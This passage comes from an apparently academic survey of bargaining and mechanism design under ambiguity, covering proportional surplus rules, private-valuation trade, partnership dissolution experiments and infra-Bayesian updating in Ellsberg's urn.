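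Nash's solution lacks this property. In the example with two fallbacks of 2, suppose party 1 splits into two companies with fallbacks of 1 each. Three parties now divide the surplus of 3 equally, so the two companies get 2 each, for a total of 4, compared with the 3.5 party 1 got before the split.

Gutjahr and colleagues keep the part of the rescaling axiom that concerns units, so it makes no difference whether the parties count in euros or dollars. They drop the part that lets each party choose its own zero. They argue that if one party puts a million dollars into a project and another puts in ten, an even division of the extra profit makes little sense.

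Only one solution satisfies the three axioms:

uᵢ = z × vᵢ / (v₁ + … + vₙ).

To see why, suppose the fallbacks are 3 and 1, and split the first party into three parts with fallbacks of 1 each. The four resulting parties are identical, so by symmetry each gets a quarter of z. By strategy-proofness, the original first party gets three quarters. The same argument works for all rational fallbacks, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones.

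The solution also maximizes a weighted Nash product, in which each party's gain, uᵢ − vᵢ, is raised to the power of its fallback, vᵢ. The fallback thus serves as the party's bargaining power. With z = 7 and fallbacks of 3 and 1, the parties get 5.25 and 1.75, whereas the unweighted Nash solution gives them 4.5 and 2.5.

The axiom makes ambiguity about a fallback hurt a party more. If party 1 becomes more cautious in the original example and its fallback falls from 2 to 1, party 1's value drops from 3.5 to 3 under Nash's solution. Under the proportional rule, it drops to 2.33 because party 1 also loses bargaining power.

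The rule also requires the parties to agree on what each is putting at stake. Suppose the parties with fallbacks of 3 and 1 each have 10 in the bank and include it in their payoffs whether or not they reach an agreement. Party 1 then gets 4.625 on top of its 10, instead of 5.25. The rule therefore fits joint investments, where the contributions are clear, better than it fits lawsuits or wage disputes.

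### Agreeing on how to run the project

The parties may also have to choose how to run the project. Under the proportional rule, a management decision can change z but not anyone's fraction of it, so all parties want the decision with the highest z. They also want this under Nash's solution, because each party's share of the surplus is fixed.

Suppose the project in the first example could instead earn a sure 6.8. As sole owner, party 1 would prefer the sure profit, because it values the whole uncertain project at 5.8. As a partner, it prefers the uncertain project, because z is then 7 and party 2 can pay it 3.5 instead of 3.4. The partners' choice depends only on the distributions they share, so party 1's most pessimistic distributions don't affect it.

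Gutjahr and colleagues illustrate their method with a duplex house near Munich. A couple and a family want to install 7.5 kilowatts of solar panels, which neither household can do alone. The panels cost €9,750, of which the couple pays €5,245 and the family €4,505. If they fail to agree, each household invests its money in German stocks for 20 years. The model uses 1,000 equally likely scenarios for electricity production, consumption and prices, and for stock returns.

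Both households use distortion functionals. The couple values an uncertain profit at 60% of its expected value plus 40% of its average over the worst tenth of cases. The family values it at 70% of its expected value plus 30% of its average over the worst twentieth.

| | Couple | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Value of investing in stocks | €6,030 | €5,150 |
| Value of the solar agreement | €16,145 | €13,788 |
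| Value if they shared the surplus equally | €15,407 | €14,527 |

The last row is a supplementary calculation. Replacing Nash's equal gains with the proportional rule moves about €740 from the family to the couple.

The best position for the panels is 18 degrees east of south with a tilt of 45 degrees. The position that produces the most electricity is 4 degrees west of south with a tilt of 41 degrees. Turning the panels east and tilting them more provides more power in the morning and in winter, when the households can use it themselves. They save about 30 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use and earn only 10 cents for each one they sell, so even risk-neutral households would have a reason to give up some production.

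Under the contract, the couple's payment stops rising once the profit reaches a certain level. The family holds a call option on the profit and bears most of the risk of a bad outcome. The households' attitudes to risk are illustrative, so the case shows that the method can produce a simple contract but doesn't show whether real neighbors would sign it.

### Does risk aversion make cooperation easier?

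Gutjahr and colleagues conclude that it does. They consider parties who only pool what they already have, so that M is the sum of the Rᵢ. If all the parties maximize expected profit under the same probabilities, they gain nothing by pooling. If they use coherent functionals, pooling never hurts them, by superadditivity, and often helps. Suppose one party will earn 6 in the good state and 4 in the bad one, the other will earn the reverse, and both put the chance of the good state between 0.3 and 0.7. Each values its own income at its worst-case expectation, 4.6. Together they are certain to earn 10, so pooling gains them 0.8.

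The conclusion does not extend to projects that are riskier than the fallbacks. The gain from cooperating is z minus the sum of the parties' fallbacks, and caution can lower either amount. Suppose each party has a sure fallback of 2.5, and the profit is again 10 or 4. With the original ranges, z is 7 and the parties gain 2. If both consider every chance from 0 to 1 possible, z falls to 4, below their combined fallback of 5, so they abandon the project.

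More caution can reduce the gain even when the parties only pool what they have. Suppose each party owns half of the project, and each half pays 5 or 2. With the original ranges, party 1 values its half at 2.9 and party 2 values its half at 3.5, so they gain 0.6 when party 2 takes on all the uncertainty. If party 2's range widens to 0.3 to 0.9, both halves are worth 2.9, z is 5.8, and the gain disappears. Caution increases the gain when the parties' risks offset each other, but here the gain came from party 2's greater confidence in the good state.

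### Which results need linear utility

The straight frontier and the agreement about management both depend on a sure payment raising the recipient's value by the amount paid. Suppose instead that party 1's utility is the square root of its money, while party 2's is linear, and that the odds are known. A safe plan earns 6, a risky plan earns 14 or nothing with equal probability, and neither party has any other money. If party 2 received all the profit, the risky plan would be better because its expected profit is 7. If party 1 received all the profit, the safe plan would be better because it gives party 1 a utility of 2.45, compared with an expected utility of 1.87 from the risky plan. The better plan therefore depends on how the parties divide the profit, so they cannot settle the two questions separately.

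The intersection rule also depends on positive homogeneity. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, question this property in finance because it makes an acceptable position acceptable at any scale. Without positive homogeneity, a party can assign a penalty to each distribution, with higher penalties for those it takes less seriously, and value a profit at the minimum over distributions of the expected profit plus the penalty. Barrieu and El Karoui (2007), in *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures*, show that the parties' penalties add up when they share risk optimally. The largest total value is therefore the minimum over distributions of the expected profit plus all the parties' penalties. The intersection rule is the special case where each party's penalty is zero inside its prior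 set and infinite outside it.

In this wider theory, a sure payment still raises the recipient's value by exactly the amount paid, so the frontier stays straight and the parties still agree about management. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) uses the same property to design a game whose equilibria maximize the players' total value, even when they have different prior sets. The proportional rule is harder to extend, because half of a fallback may no longer be worth half as much as the whole.

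Even with linear utility, the frontier bends if a party cannot make the payments. Suppose party 1's fallback in the first example is 4 and party 2's is 1. The Nash solution gives party 1 a sure 5, so party 2 must pay 1 from its own funds in the bad state. If party 2 has no funds, party 1 can get at most 4 in that state and needs a larger payment in the good state to compensate, which it values less than party 2 does. Under the new Nash solution, party 1 receives 6 in the good state and 4 in the bad one, which it values at 4.6 instead of 5. Party 2's value remains 2.

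## Private valuations: trade, partnership break-ups and laboratory evidence

In most examples so far, the parties knew what each agreement was worth to the other side. In practice, a buyer rarely knows the lowest price a seller would accept, and both have a reason to misstate their limits. If an agreement depends on what the parties say about themselves, they can reach it only if honesty serves their interests.

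### Why private information blocks trade

Suppose Ann can supply an item at cost c, and Ben values it at v. Each knows only their own number, and the two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If they traded whenever v exceeded c, they would gain 1/6 between them on average. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rule achieves this average gain if the traders take part voluntarily, have no reason to lie, and receive no outside money. The result holds for any independent distributions with positive density over overlapping intervals.

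For the uniform case, we can compare what trade creates with what honesty costs:

1. If Ben's value is slightly above s, he can report s. He then trades as often as a buyer with value s and pays the same, but gets slightly more out of the item. To remove this temptation, the rule must let his expected gain rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of trading.
2. Under efficient trade, Ben's chance of trading is v. His expected gain must therefore be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all his possible values.
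3. By the same reasoning, Ann needs 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6.

They can still trade, but less often. If both name a price and trade at the midpoint whenever Ben's is higher, then in one equilibrium they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. This loses about 16% of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary rule without outside money loses less. The best feasible equal split of average gains falls from 0.083 each to 0.070.

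### How fear can make honesty pay

Traders who assume the worst can sometimes do better. *Mechanism design with maxmin agents* (Wolitzky, 2016) studies traders who know little beyond the range of possible valuations and the other side's average valuation. Two traders might be in this position if they started with the same probabilities and neither knows what the other has since learned about its own valuation.

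Under Wolitzky's main rule, Ann reports her cost c, Ben reports his value v, and they trade if v exceeds c. Each gets a fraction of the reported gain, and that fraction depends only on their own report. Suppose Ben's prior set contains every distribution under which Ann's average cost is 0.3. If he reports r, his worst case is that her cost is either 0 or r, which is just high enough to prevent trade. Because the average must be 0.3, his chance of trading is then 1 − 0.3/r. A lower report makes trade fail at a lower cost, so failure can be more likely in the worst case.

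The table shows what two reports are worth to Ben if his true value is 0.9. The last column is for an expected-utility buyer who is sure that Ann's cost is 0 with probability 2/3 and 0.9 otherwise. This distribution is also the maxmin buyer's worst case when he reports honestly.

| Ben's report | Worst-case chance of trade | Price if Ann's cost is 0 | Value to a maxmin buyer | Value with a fixed belief |
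|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.494 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.416 | 0.242 | 0.323 |

The lower report saves either buyer the same amount when Ann's cost is 0. The buyer with a fixed belief still expects to trade two times out of three, so he lies. With the lower report, the maxmin buyer fears a cost of 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the lower chance of trading outweighs the better price. In general, a report of r is worth v(1 − 0.3/r) − 0.3 ln(r/0.3) to the maxmin buyer, which is highest when r equals v.

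The rule works only if the fractions that keep both traders honest add up to no more than 1. If Ann's average cost is 0.3 and Ben's average value is 0.7, each trader needs at most 48% of the gain, and a third party keeps the remainder. If the averages are 0.25 and 0.75, the most favorable types need 54% each, so the rule would require a subsidy. Writing c* and v* for the averages, Wolitzky proves that efficient trade is possible exactly when

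[c*/(1 − c*)] ln(1/c*) + [(1 − v*)/v*] ln(1/(1 − v*)) ≥ 1,

provided that the prior sets include the two-point distributions the argument uses. A lower average cost or a higher average value makes the condition harder to meet, because traders who are confident of trading have less to fear from misreporting.

A simpler rule is enough if the average cost is at least as high as the average value. In the uniform example both averages are 0.5, so Ann and Ben can fix a reference price of 0.5. If both accept it, they trade at that price. If only one accepts and v exceeds c, they trade at the other's value or cost. If Ben's value is 0.4, he therefore pays 0.4 in any trade and gains nothing. Reporting 0.3 could lower the price, but his prior set includes the possibility that Ann's cost is certainly 0.5. Neither report leads to a trade in that case, so his worst-case expected gain from lying is also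 zero.

This gives Ben only a weak reason to be honest, since the lower report is never worse for him and is better against some sellers. Wolitzky shows that slightly different rules remove this weakness whenever the condition above holds. The analysis also assumes that traders do not see randomizing their reports as a hedge, although the reference rule works even if they do.

More ambiguity does not always help. If both traders are certain that v exceeds c, efficient trade is easy to arrange. Adding a distribution under which the trade might be unprofitable can make efficient trade impossible again.

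### Complete ignorance

In *Uncertainty, efficiency and incentive compatibility*, De Castro and Yannelis (2018) consider preferences that are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic. They show that every efficient allocation is compatible with honest reporting if and only if people judge by the worst case, with no restriction on their beliefs. *Incentive Compatibility under Ambiguity* extends the result to groups that coordinate their lies.

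In the trading example, a completely ignorant Ben cannot rule out that Ann's cost is 1. No report would then lead to a profitable trade, so he has nothing to gain by lying. If money changes hands only when they trade, he also values taking part at zero, the same as staying at home. The gain measured by completed trades is large, but it does not appear in the worst-case values that the Nash solution multiplies. Under Wolitzky's rule, by contrast, Ben valued taking part at 0.27.

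### A falling price and a buyer who cannot wait

Wolitzky's result needs a good deal of ambiguity, but Bose and Mutuswami (2012), in *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment*, show that trade can be almost efficient with very little. In their model, the buyer, Ben, gives weight 1 − ε to one distribution F of the cost to the seller, Ann, and weight ε to a distribution he knows nothing about, which economists call epsilon-contamination. A third party announces a series of falling prices. At each price it asks Ann whether she would sell and, if she agrees, asks Ben whether he would buy. The process ends when both accept a price or Ann refuses one.

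Suppose F is uniform and Ben's value is 0.8. If ε is zero, Ben waits until the price falls to 0.4, where a lower price no longer justifies the risk that Ann will withdraw. If ε is 0.1 and the price falls in steps of 0.001, he buys at about 0.79. At every step, his worst case includes at least a 10% chance that Ann withdraws before the next price. Waiting one more step would save him 0.001 but risk the gain from buying now, so he buys once that gain reaches about 0.009. He would still like to wait for a much lower price, but he knows that he would buy at the next one.

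With small enough steps, trade happens whenever v exceeds c by more than a tiny margin, and Ann gets almost all of the gain. The mechanism works by exploiting Ben's pessimism. At the start, he values a binding plan to wait for 0.4 at 0.144 but values what he will actually do at less than 0.01. If he could send an agent with fixed instructions, he would, and many efficient trades would fail again.

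Bose and Mutuswami acknowledge that their method does not work for a designer who also wants to divide the gains fairly. Their method depends on asking Ben repeatedly, because if the traders report only once, a little ambiguity can improve the outcome only a little. Wolitzky objects that such mechanisms need traders whose preferences change over time and who update their beliefs in a particular way. Other designs use ambiguous terms to induce traders to reveal information, which works only if the traders apply the maxmin rule to the mechanism itself.

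Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*, use delay to make honest reporting optimal whatever the traders believe about each other's values. Ann and Ben trade at a price halfway between their reports, but they trade later when the reported gain is smaller. The delay reduces the present value of the trade to a fraction v − c of its immediate value. If Ben reports r, his payoff is (r − c)(v − (r + c)/2), which is highest at r = v whatever Ann's cost is. A maxmin buyer is therefore honest under any prior set, and the traders share what remains equally, as in Nash's solution. In the uniform example, delay loses half the possible gains on average, compared with 16% when the traders name prices and split the difference.

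### Dissolving a partnership

Efficient trade is easier between two partners who each own half of a company than between a buyer and a seller, because either partner may end up buying. Even expected-utility maximizers can divide the company efficiently under a suitable rule. Many American partnership contracts instead use the Texas shoot-out. One partner, the divider, names a price for half the company, and the other, the chooser, must either buy the divider's half or sell their own at that price.

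Suppose the divider values the whole company at x. Naming a price of x/2 guarantees a payoff of x/2, since the divider either buys the company for x/2 or receives x/2 in cash. Any other price risks a lower payoff, because the chooser might sell at a higher price or buy at a lower one. A divider who knows nothing about the chooser therefore names x/2.

The same bid is best for such a partner in a split-the-difference auction. Both partners name a price for half the company, and the higher bidder buys the other's half at the average of the two bids. A partner who bids x/2 therefore never buys for more than x/2 or sells for less. Van Essen and Wooders characterize these guarantees for both procedures, and for a third in which the partners bid over several rounds, in *Dissolving a partnership securely* (2019).

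In an invented example, Ann values the company at 10 and Ben values it at 6. If both bid cautiously, Ann always ends up owning it, but the payoffs depend on the procedure.

| Procedure | Price | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot-out, Ann names the price | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shoot-out, Ben names the price | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Split-the-difference auction | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If Ann and Ben remain joint owners when they disagree, the auction gives the Nash solution. Each half is worth 5 to Ann and 3 to Ben, so breaking up the partnership creates a surplus of 2, and each partner gets 1. The same is true for any two values, so partners who know nothing about each other can reach the Nash solution because they are cautious. A shoot-out gives the same payoffs on average if a coin toss decides who names the price.

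### Partial ambiguity in the shoot-out

Dividers who maximize expected utility often name a price other than half their value. Suppose the chooser's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A divider who values the company at 0.2 expects the chooser to buy, so names 0.175 instead of 0.1. This raises the divider's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.1225. But if the chooser's value is 0.3, the chooser sells at that price, and the company goes to the partner who values it less. According to *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2024), when values are uniformly distributed, such misallocations lose 6.25% of the gains from an efficient break-up.

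Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, connect this case to complete caution. Their divider starts with a distribution F for the chooser's value but considers every distribution G for which G(x) lies between F(x − ε) and F(x + ε). For a uniform F, the best prices are:

| Divider's value | No ambiguity | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
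| 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.375 | 0.4 |

A price above half the divider's value benefits the divider only if the chooser is likely to buy, so the worst distribution makes the chooser's value as low as possible. For a price below half, the worst distribution makes it as high as possible. When ε is 0.2, the chooser's median value could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A divider whose own value lies in that range cannot count on the chooser either buying or selling, and so names half their value. Outside the range, the divider still tries to profit, but by less. At a value of 0.2, the best price is worth 0.1025 in the worst case, barely more than the 0.1 guaranteed by naming half. Every divider names half their value once ε reaches 0.5, although ignorance is complete only at ε = 1.

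Ambiguity therefore makes the shoot-out more efficient, because prices near half the divider's value make it less likely that the business goes to the owner who values it less. It also makes starting a shoot-out less attractive. Bauch and Riedel show that a risk-neutral owner never prefers to be the divider. They argue that this explains why the clause discourages partners from splitting up over minor quarrels. Van Essen and Wooders cite a 2022 laboratory experiment by Brown and Van Essen in which subjects accepted substantial waiting costs to avoid naming the price.

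Their own remedy is to have both partners name a price before a random draw decides whose price counts. This is efficient when the odds are known, because both partners use the same bidding rule and the one with the higher value always names the higher price. A completely cautious partner still names half their value.

### Breaking up over an Ellsberg urn

In these theories, each partner knows what the company is worth to them and is unsure only about the other partner. In *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, Oechssler and Roomets (2023) tested the procedures with an asset whose value was ambiguous. They recruited 220 subjects in Heidelberg and gave each €10 and half of an asset worth either €20 or nothing. A bag held 20 marbles, each blue or yellow, in unknown proportions. At the end, the asset's owner chose a color and received the €20 if a marble drawn from the bag was that color.

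Each subject went through three procedures in random order, with a new partner each time: free negotiation, the shoot-out and the split-the-difference auction. In free negotiation, a pair had five minutes to chat and make offers, and lost the asset if they did not agree. To find out who valued the asset more, the experimenters later asked subjects what sure amount they considered as good as a similar bet on €15. On average, subjects valued the bet at €5.80 when they drew from the bag and at €6.78 when it depended on a fair coin. About 44% were ambiguity-averse by this measure, 45% were neutral, and 11% preferred ambiguity.

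| | Free negotiation | Shoot-out | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset went to the partner who valued it more | 45% | 61% | 64% |
| Share of the possible surplus achieved | 58% | 83% | 85% |

The auction's small lead over the shoot-out was statistically significant, as was the poor result of free negotiation. The two structured procedures lost 15% to 17% of the possible surplus, but giving the asset to a random partner would have lost only about 20%, since subjects valued the asset, a bet, at €5.80 on average and the higher value in a pair averaged €7.22. By this supplementary calculation, the auction achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement over random assignment, and the shoot-out about an eighth.

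Free negotiation did badly because 32% of pairs failed to agree. Pairs that did agree assigned the asset slightly better than the structured procedures did. Oechssler and Roomets suspect that ambiguity caused the failures. In a 2021 experiment by Hyndman on bargaining with risky outcomes, fewer than 3% of pairs that could chat failed to agree within four minutes. In a 2020 experiment by Ingersoll and Roomets with almost the same software, about 10% failed. However, these studies differ in their subjects and tasks as well as in the type of uncertainty. In Heidelberg, no pairs negotiated over a bag with known contents, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of ambiguity.

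The maxmin rule alone does not predict these failures. Subjects who disagreed were certain to get only their €10, so ambiguity about the asset should have reduced what the pair had to share without making any agreement worse than disagreeing. Oechssler and Roomets suggest that some subjects made very low offers because they expected their partners to place little value on an ambiguous asset. The chats also show stubbornness, as when one subject demanded more than €17 and let the asset expire after the partner refused.

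Bids in the structured procedures did not follow the cautious rule either. Under that rule, subjects name half their value, so their price should rise by 50 cents for each extra euro of value. It rose by 14 cents in the auction and 11 cents for dividers. Choosers do best to sell exactly when the price exceeds half their value, whatever they believe, yet their lowest acceptable price rose by only 7 cents, which was not significantly different from zero. Errors in measuring the values would make these increases look too small, so the figures do not rule out caution, but they do not support the theory that ambiguity makes people bid half their value.

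Oechssler and Roomets also cite an experiment by Yu and Chmura (2012) on an auction in which the winner pays their own bid. Partners who started with equal shares bid more under ambiguity than the standard equilibrium predicts.

### Ambiguity about the other person

In an alternating-offer experiment in Jena, Germany, the only ambiguity concerned the other player's behavior. Each of the 716 participants was either a proposer or a responder. The proposer offered the responder part of 100 points, and the responder set the lowest offer they would accept. If the offer was below this minimum, there was a known probability p of a second round, in which the responder divided a smaller sum, N, and kept their own part even if the proposer rejected the division. A selfish responder can therefore expect about Np by refusing, and standard theory predicts that the proposer will offer this amount.

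The researchers used 25 combinations of N and p and gave no feedback between rounds. On average, proposers offered too much when the prediction was below 50 and too little when it was above. Responders' demands rose more steeply with N and p than proposers' offers did. When both N and p were large, about 40% of pairs failed to agree in the first round. One proposer in nine offered 50 every time.

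A responder who refuses an offer faces only known odds, while a proposer has to guess what the responder will accept and how generous the responder will be later. Proposers reacted less to the odds, which is consistent with the researchers' view that ambiguity about other people makes bargainers less sensitive to probabilities. But a taste for equal division would also keep offers near 50. The experiment included no proposers who knew how likely each offer was to succeed, so it cannot separate ambiguity aversion from fairness or mistaken beliefs.

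The researchers also did not estimate the maxmin rule. A maxmin proposer whose prior set contained every possible demand would offer 99 points, the only offer that no responder could refuse. When N was at least 50, most offers stayed close to 50 points, so if these proposers were averse to ambiguity, they still ruled out many possible demands.

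## Infra-Bayesian agents: utility scales, new information and renegotiation

Two maxmin parties can sign a contract they both like, then hear news that makes them both prefer terms they would have rejected earlier. Infra-Bayesianism attaches offsets to its measures mainly to prevent such reversals. But offsets are amounts of utility, so they also tie the agent's preferences to a particular utility scale, whereas the scale is arbitrary in Nash's theory.

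### Measures with offsets

In the full version of infra-Bayesianism, each element of an agent's set is a pair (m, b). The measure m gives every state a weight of zero or more, but the weights need not add up to 1. The offset b is an amount of utility, also zero or more, that the agent counts whatever it chooses. The agent values an act f by

V(f) = minimum over (m, b) of m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the weighted sum of the utilities that f yields in each state. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, programmed a simple agent of this kind. They write each measure as a probability distribution multiplied by a factor λ, which is its total weight. The theory also requires that a sure utility of 0 be worth 0 and a sure utility of 1 be worth 1.

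If every measure is a probability distribution and every offset is zero, V is the maxmin rule. Infra-Bayesians call such a set crisp. Appel and Kosoy use only crisp sets in their paper on robust decision making, so everything proved so far about maxmin agents also applies to the agents there.

With offsets, V is still concave because it is a minimum of affine functions, so the feasible set stays convex when the parties divide a good. Only the last step of the earlier proof needs to change. In that step, a party that got more than its target threw away enough to shrink its value by a known factor. Now the factor is unknown, but the party's value falls continuously to 0 as it throws away more, so at some point it equals the target.

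Multiplying utilities by a constant, or adding a constant to them, no longer has a predictable effect. Suppose there are two states and the set has the elements ((0.5, 0.5), 0) and ((0.8, 0), 0.2). One can read the second element as an 80% chance of state 1 and a 20% chance of another event that gives the agent a utility of 1 whatever it chooses.

| Utilities in states 1 and 2 | By the first element | By the second element | Value |
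|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.0625 and 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.125 |

The agent prefers a sure 0.25 to the act (0, 1). Multiplying all the utilities by 0.25 gives the last two rows, where the agent prefers the uncertain act. The offset of 0.2 does not shrink with the utilities, so the second element is no longer the worst case. Adding a constant to the utilities also does not always raise an act's value by that constant. The act (0, 0.5) is worth 0.2, but adding 0.5 to both utilities raises its value to 0.6, not 0.7.

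The value of a sure outcome can differ from its utility. If one element has a total weight of 2 and no offset, and another has no weight and an offset of 1, a sure utility of 0.5 is worth 1, the same as the best outcome.

### Units and stakes

Nash's rescaling axiom still holds if one converts the offsets along with the utilities. When utility u becomes au + k, an offset b attached to a measure of total weight λ must become ab + k(1 − λ). Every value V then becomes aV + k, and the same agreement maximizes the product of the gains. In the example, multiplying by 0.25 turns the offset of 0.2 into 0.05. The uncertain act in the last row is then worth 0.05, still less than the sure 0.0625.

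For an expected-utility party or a maxmin party with linear utility, dividing every payoff by four only changes the unit and has no effect, but it does affect a party with offsets. In an invented example, Ann has the two-element set above, and Ben is sure that state 1 has probability 0.75. Both have linear utility and get nothing if they disagree. The table gives the Nash solution for two amounts they might divide.

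| Amount in each state | Ann's part in states 1 and 2 | Value to Ann and Ben, as a fraction of the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% and 100% | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 1 | 37.5% and 62.5% | 0.5 and 0.5625 |

When the amount is small, Ann's second element is never the worst case. She bargains as if the states were equally likely and takes everything in state 2, which Ben considers improbable. When the amount is large, an agreement that gives her nothing in state 1 is worth only 0.2 to her, so she needs a share in that state, and Ben has to give up part of the amount in the state he values most. Two maxmin parties with linear utility would divide both amounts in the same proportions. With an agent like Ann, the division depends on whether the parties negotiate one large contract or several small ones as separate problems.

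### A reversal in Ellsberg's urn

In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of red is 1/3, and the chance of black, q, can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A maxmin agent values a bet on black or yellow at 2/3 and a bet on red or yellow at 1/3. Suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. Both bets would have paid the same if the ball were yellow, so the announcement does not seem to be a reason to prefer either one.

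The most obvious way to update on the news is to apply Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the prior set. The chance of red then becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent now values the bet that needs red at 1/3 and the bet that needs black at 0, which reverses its earlier ranking. When it valued the bet on red or yellow before the announcement, it assumed that there were few yellow balls. When it values the bet that needs black afterwards, it assumes that there are few black balls, even though fewer black balls would have meant more yellow ones.

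A partner can profit from this. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 1 on black or yellow. After the announcement, the partner offers to exchange it for a ticket on red, for a fee of 0.1. The agent accepts because it now values the red ticket minus the fee at 1/3 − 0.1, and its current ticket at 0. Before the announcement, however, it valued a plan to make this exchange whenever the ball is not yellow at only 0.23, compared with 0.67 for keeping the ticket.

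The partner can even make a profit without risk:

1. The agent starts with a ticket on red or yellow. Before any announcement, it pays 0.1 to exchange this for a ticket on black or yellow.
2. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay 1, and the agent has lost 0.1.
3. If the ball is not yellow, the agent pays another 0.1 to get the first ticket back. It has lost 0.2 and holds what it started with.

An agent that foresaw the third step would refuse the first, but it would still be worse off than if it could stick to a plan. If it knew that it would exchange black for red after the announcement, even without a fee, a ticket on black or yellow would be worth 1/3 to it instead of 2/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 not to hear the announcement. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a similar urn to show that information can have negative value for agents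 that later depart from their plans.

### Keeping the excluded branch

For each element (m, b), the infra-Bayesian update removes the weight that m gives to the excluded states, then adds to b that weight times the utility the agent would have received there. In the urn, if yellow would have paid 1, each distribution becomes a measure with weights of 1/3 on red and q on black, and an offset of 2/3 − q.

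A bet on black is now worth q + (2/3 − q), which is 2/3 for every q. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q), which has a minimum of 1/3 at q = 2/3. The agent gave the two bets these same values before the announcement, so it refuses the exchange.

The method works for any set and any new information. After the update, m(f) + b is the same sum as before, with the terms for the excluded states moved into the offset. The agent then subtracts a constant from all its values and divides them by another, so that utilities of 0 and 1 are again worth 0 and 1. Neither operation changes the ranking of options. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their agent makes the same choices as a Bayesian one in this case. They also note that the update creates no new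 corners of the set, so a program only has to keep track of the original ones.

To stay consistent, the agent must remember what it would have received in states that did not occur. If yellow would have paid nothing, the offsets are zero, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0. Two agents with the same prior set can therefore receive the same information and choose opposite bets, because their contracts specified different payoffs in the states that did not occur.

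The resulting preferences can look strange to anyone who does not know the earlier plan. If yellow pays nothing and the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it prefers a bet on red to a sure 0.9. It does so because a promise of 0.9 unless the ball is yellow was worth only 0.3 at the start, when all the non-red balls might have been yellow, while the bet on red was worth 1/3. The preference makes little sense as a judgment about the ball, since two-thirds of the remaining balls may be black.

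In some cases the update leaves the agent unable to rank its options. Suppose the agent receives nothing on red or yellow and then learns that the ball is black. Its worst case was an urn with no black balls, so every payment on black was worth 0 before the update. All its options are still worth 0 afterward, and the agent cannot rescale them so that a sure payment of 1 is worth 1.

A crisp set usually stops being crisp after the agent first receives new information, so the problem of scale returns. In the case where yellow would have paid 1, suppose the remaining bets pay 3 instead of 1. A bet on red is then worth 1 and a bet on black 2/3, which reverses their ranking at the smaller stakes. This is consistent with the agent's original preferences over the larger bets, but a partner who knew only how the agent ranked the smaller ones would predict the wrong choice.

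### Rectangular prior sets

Economists have more often kept the maxmin rule and changed the prior set. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, assume that an agent follows the maxmin rule at every stage and ignores branches that the news has ruled out. They prove that, under some further conditions, the agent's choices are dynamically consistent exactly when it updates each prior separately and its prior set is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if combining one prior's probabilities for the next announcement with the beliefs that other priors imply after each announcement always gives a distribution in the set.

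The set for the urn is not rectangular. With q = 2/3, the announcement "not yellow" is certain. With q = 0, red is certain once the agent hears that announcement. Combining the first probability with the second conditional probability gives a distribution under which red is certain from the start, although the agent knows that only a third of the balls are red.

The smallest rectangular set containing the original includes this distribution. An agent with the larger set values a bet on black or yellow at 0 and a bet on red or yellow at 1/3. The agent is consistent, but only because it no longer ranks the bets as most of Ellsberg's subjects did. Epstein and Schneider work through the same urn with a narrower range for the unknown color, get the same reversal, and concede that dynamic consistency is problematic in such settings.

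They argue that rectangularity is natural where people form beliefs one step at a time. In one example, a quantity goes up or down by 1 in every period, and the chance of a rise always lies in the same interval, whatever has happened before. Any combination of one-step probabilities is then possible, so the set of distributions is rectangular from the start. Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses have this form, since in every round the environment may use any distribution in the set assigned to the agent's action. Within one such hypothesis, updating each distribution separately creates no inconsistency, and the agent does not need offsets.

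Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the first announcement in the urn example were whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is known and does not constrain how the remaining probability is split between the other two colors. Bargainers who rely on this remedy therefore have to know in advance what they will learn and when.

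### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the maxmin rule and the original prior set, but let the agent discard some priors when news arrives. Which priors it discards depends on what it chose earlier and what else it could have chosen. They require the chosen option to remain at least as good as any feasible option that differs from it only in states that are still possible.

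Suppose the agent chose the bet on black or yellow over the bet on red or yellow. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it can keep only the priors under which black is at least as likely as red. The chance of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1/2, so a bet on black is worth 1/2 and a bet on red is worth 1/3. If yellow instead paid nothing and the agent chose red, it keeps only the priors under which red is at least as likely as black.

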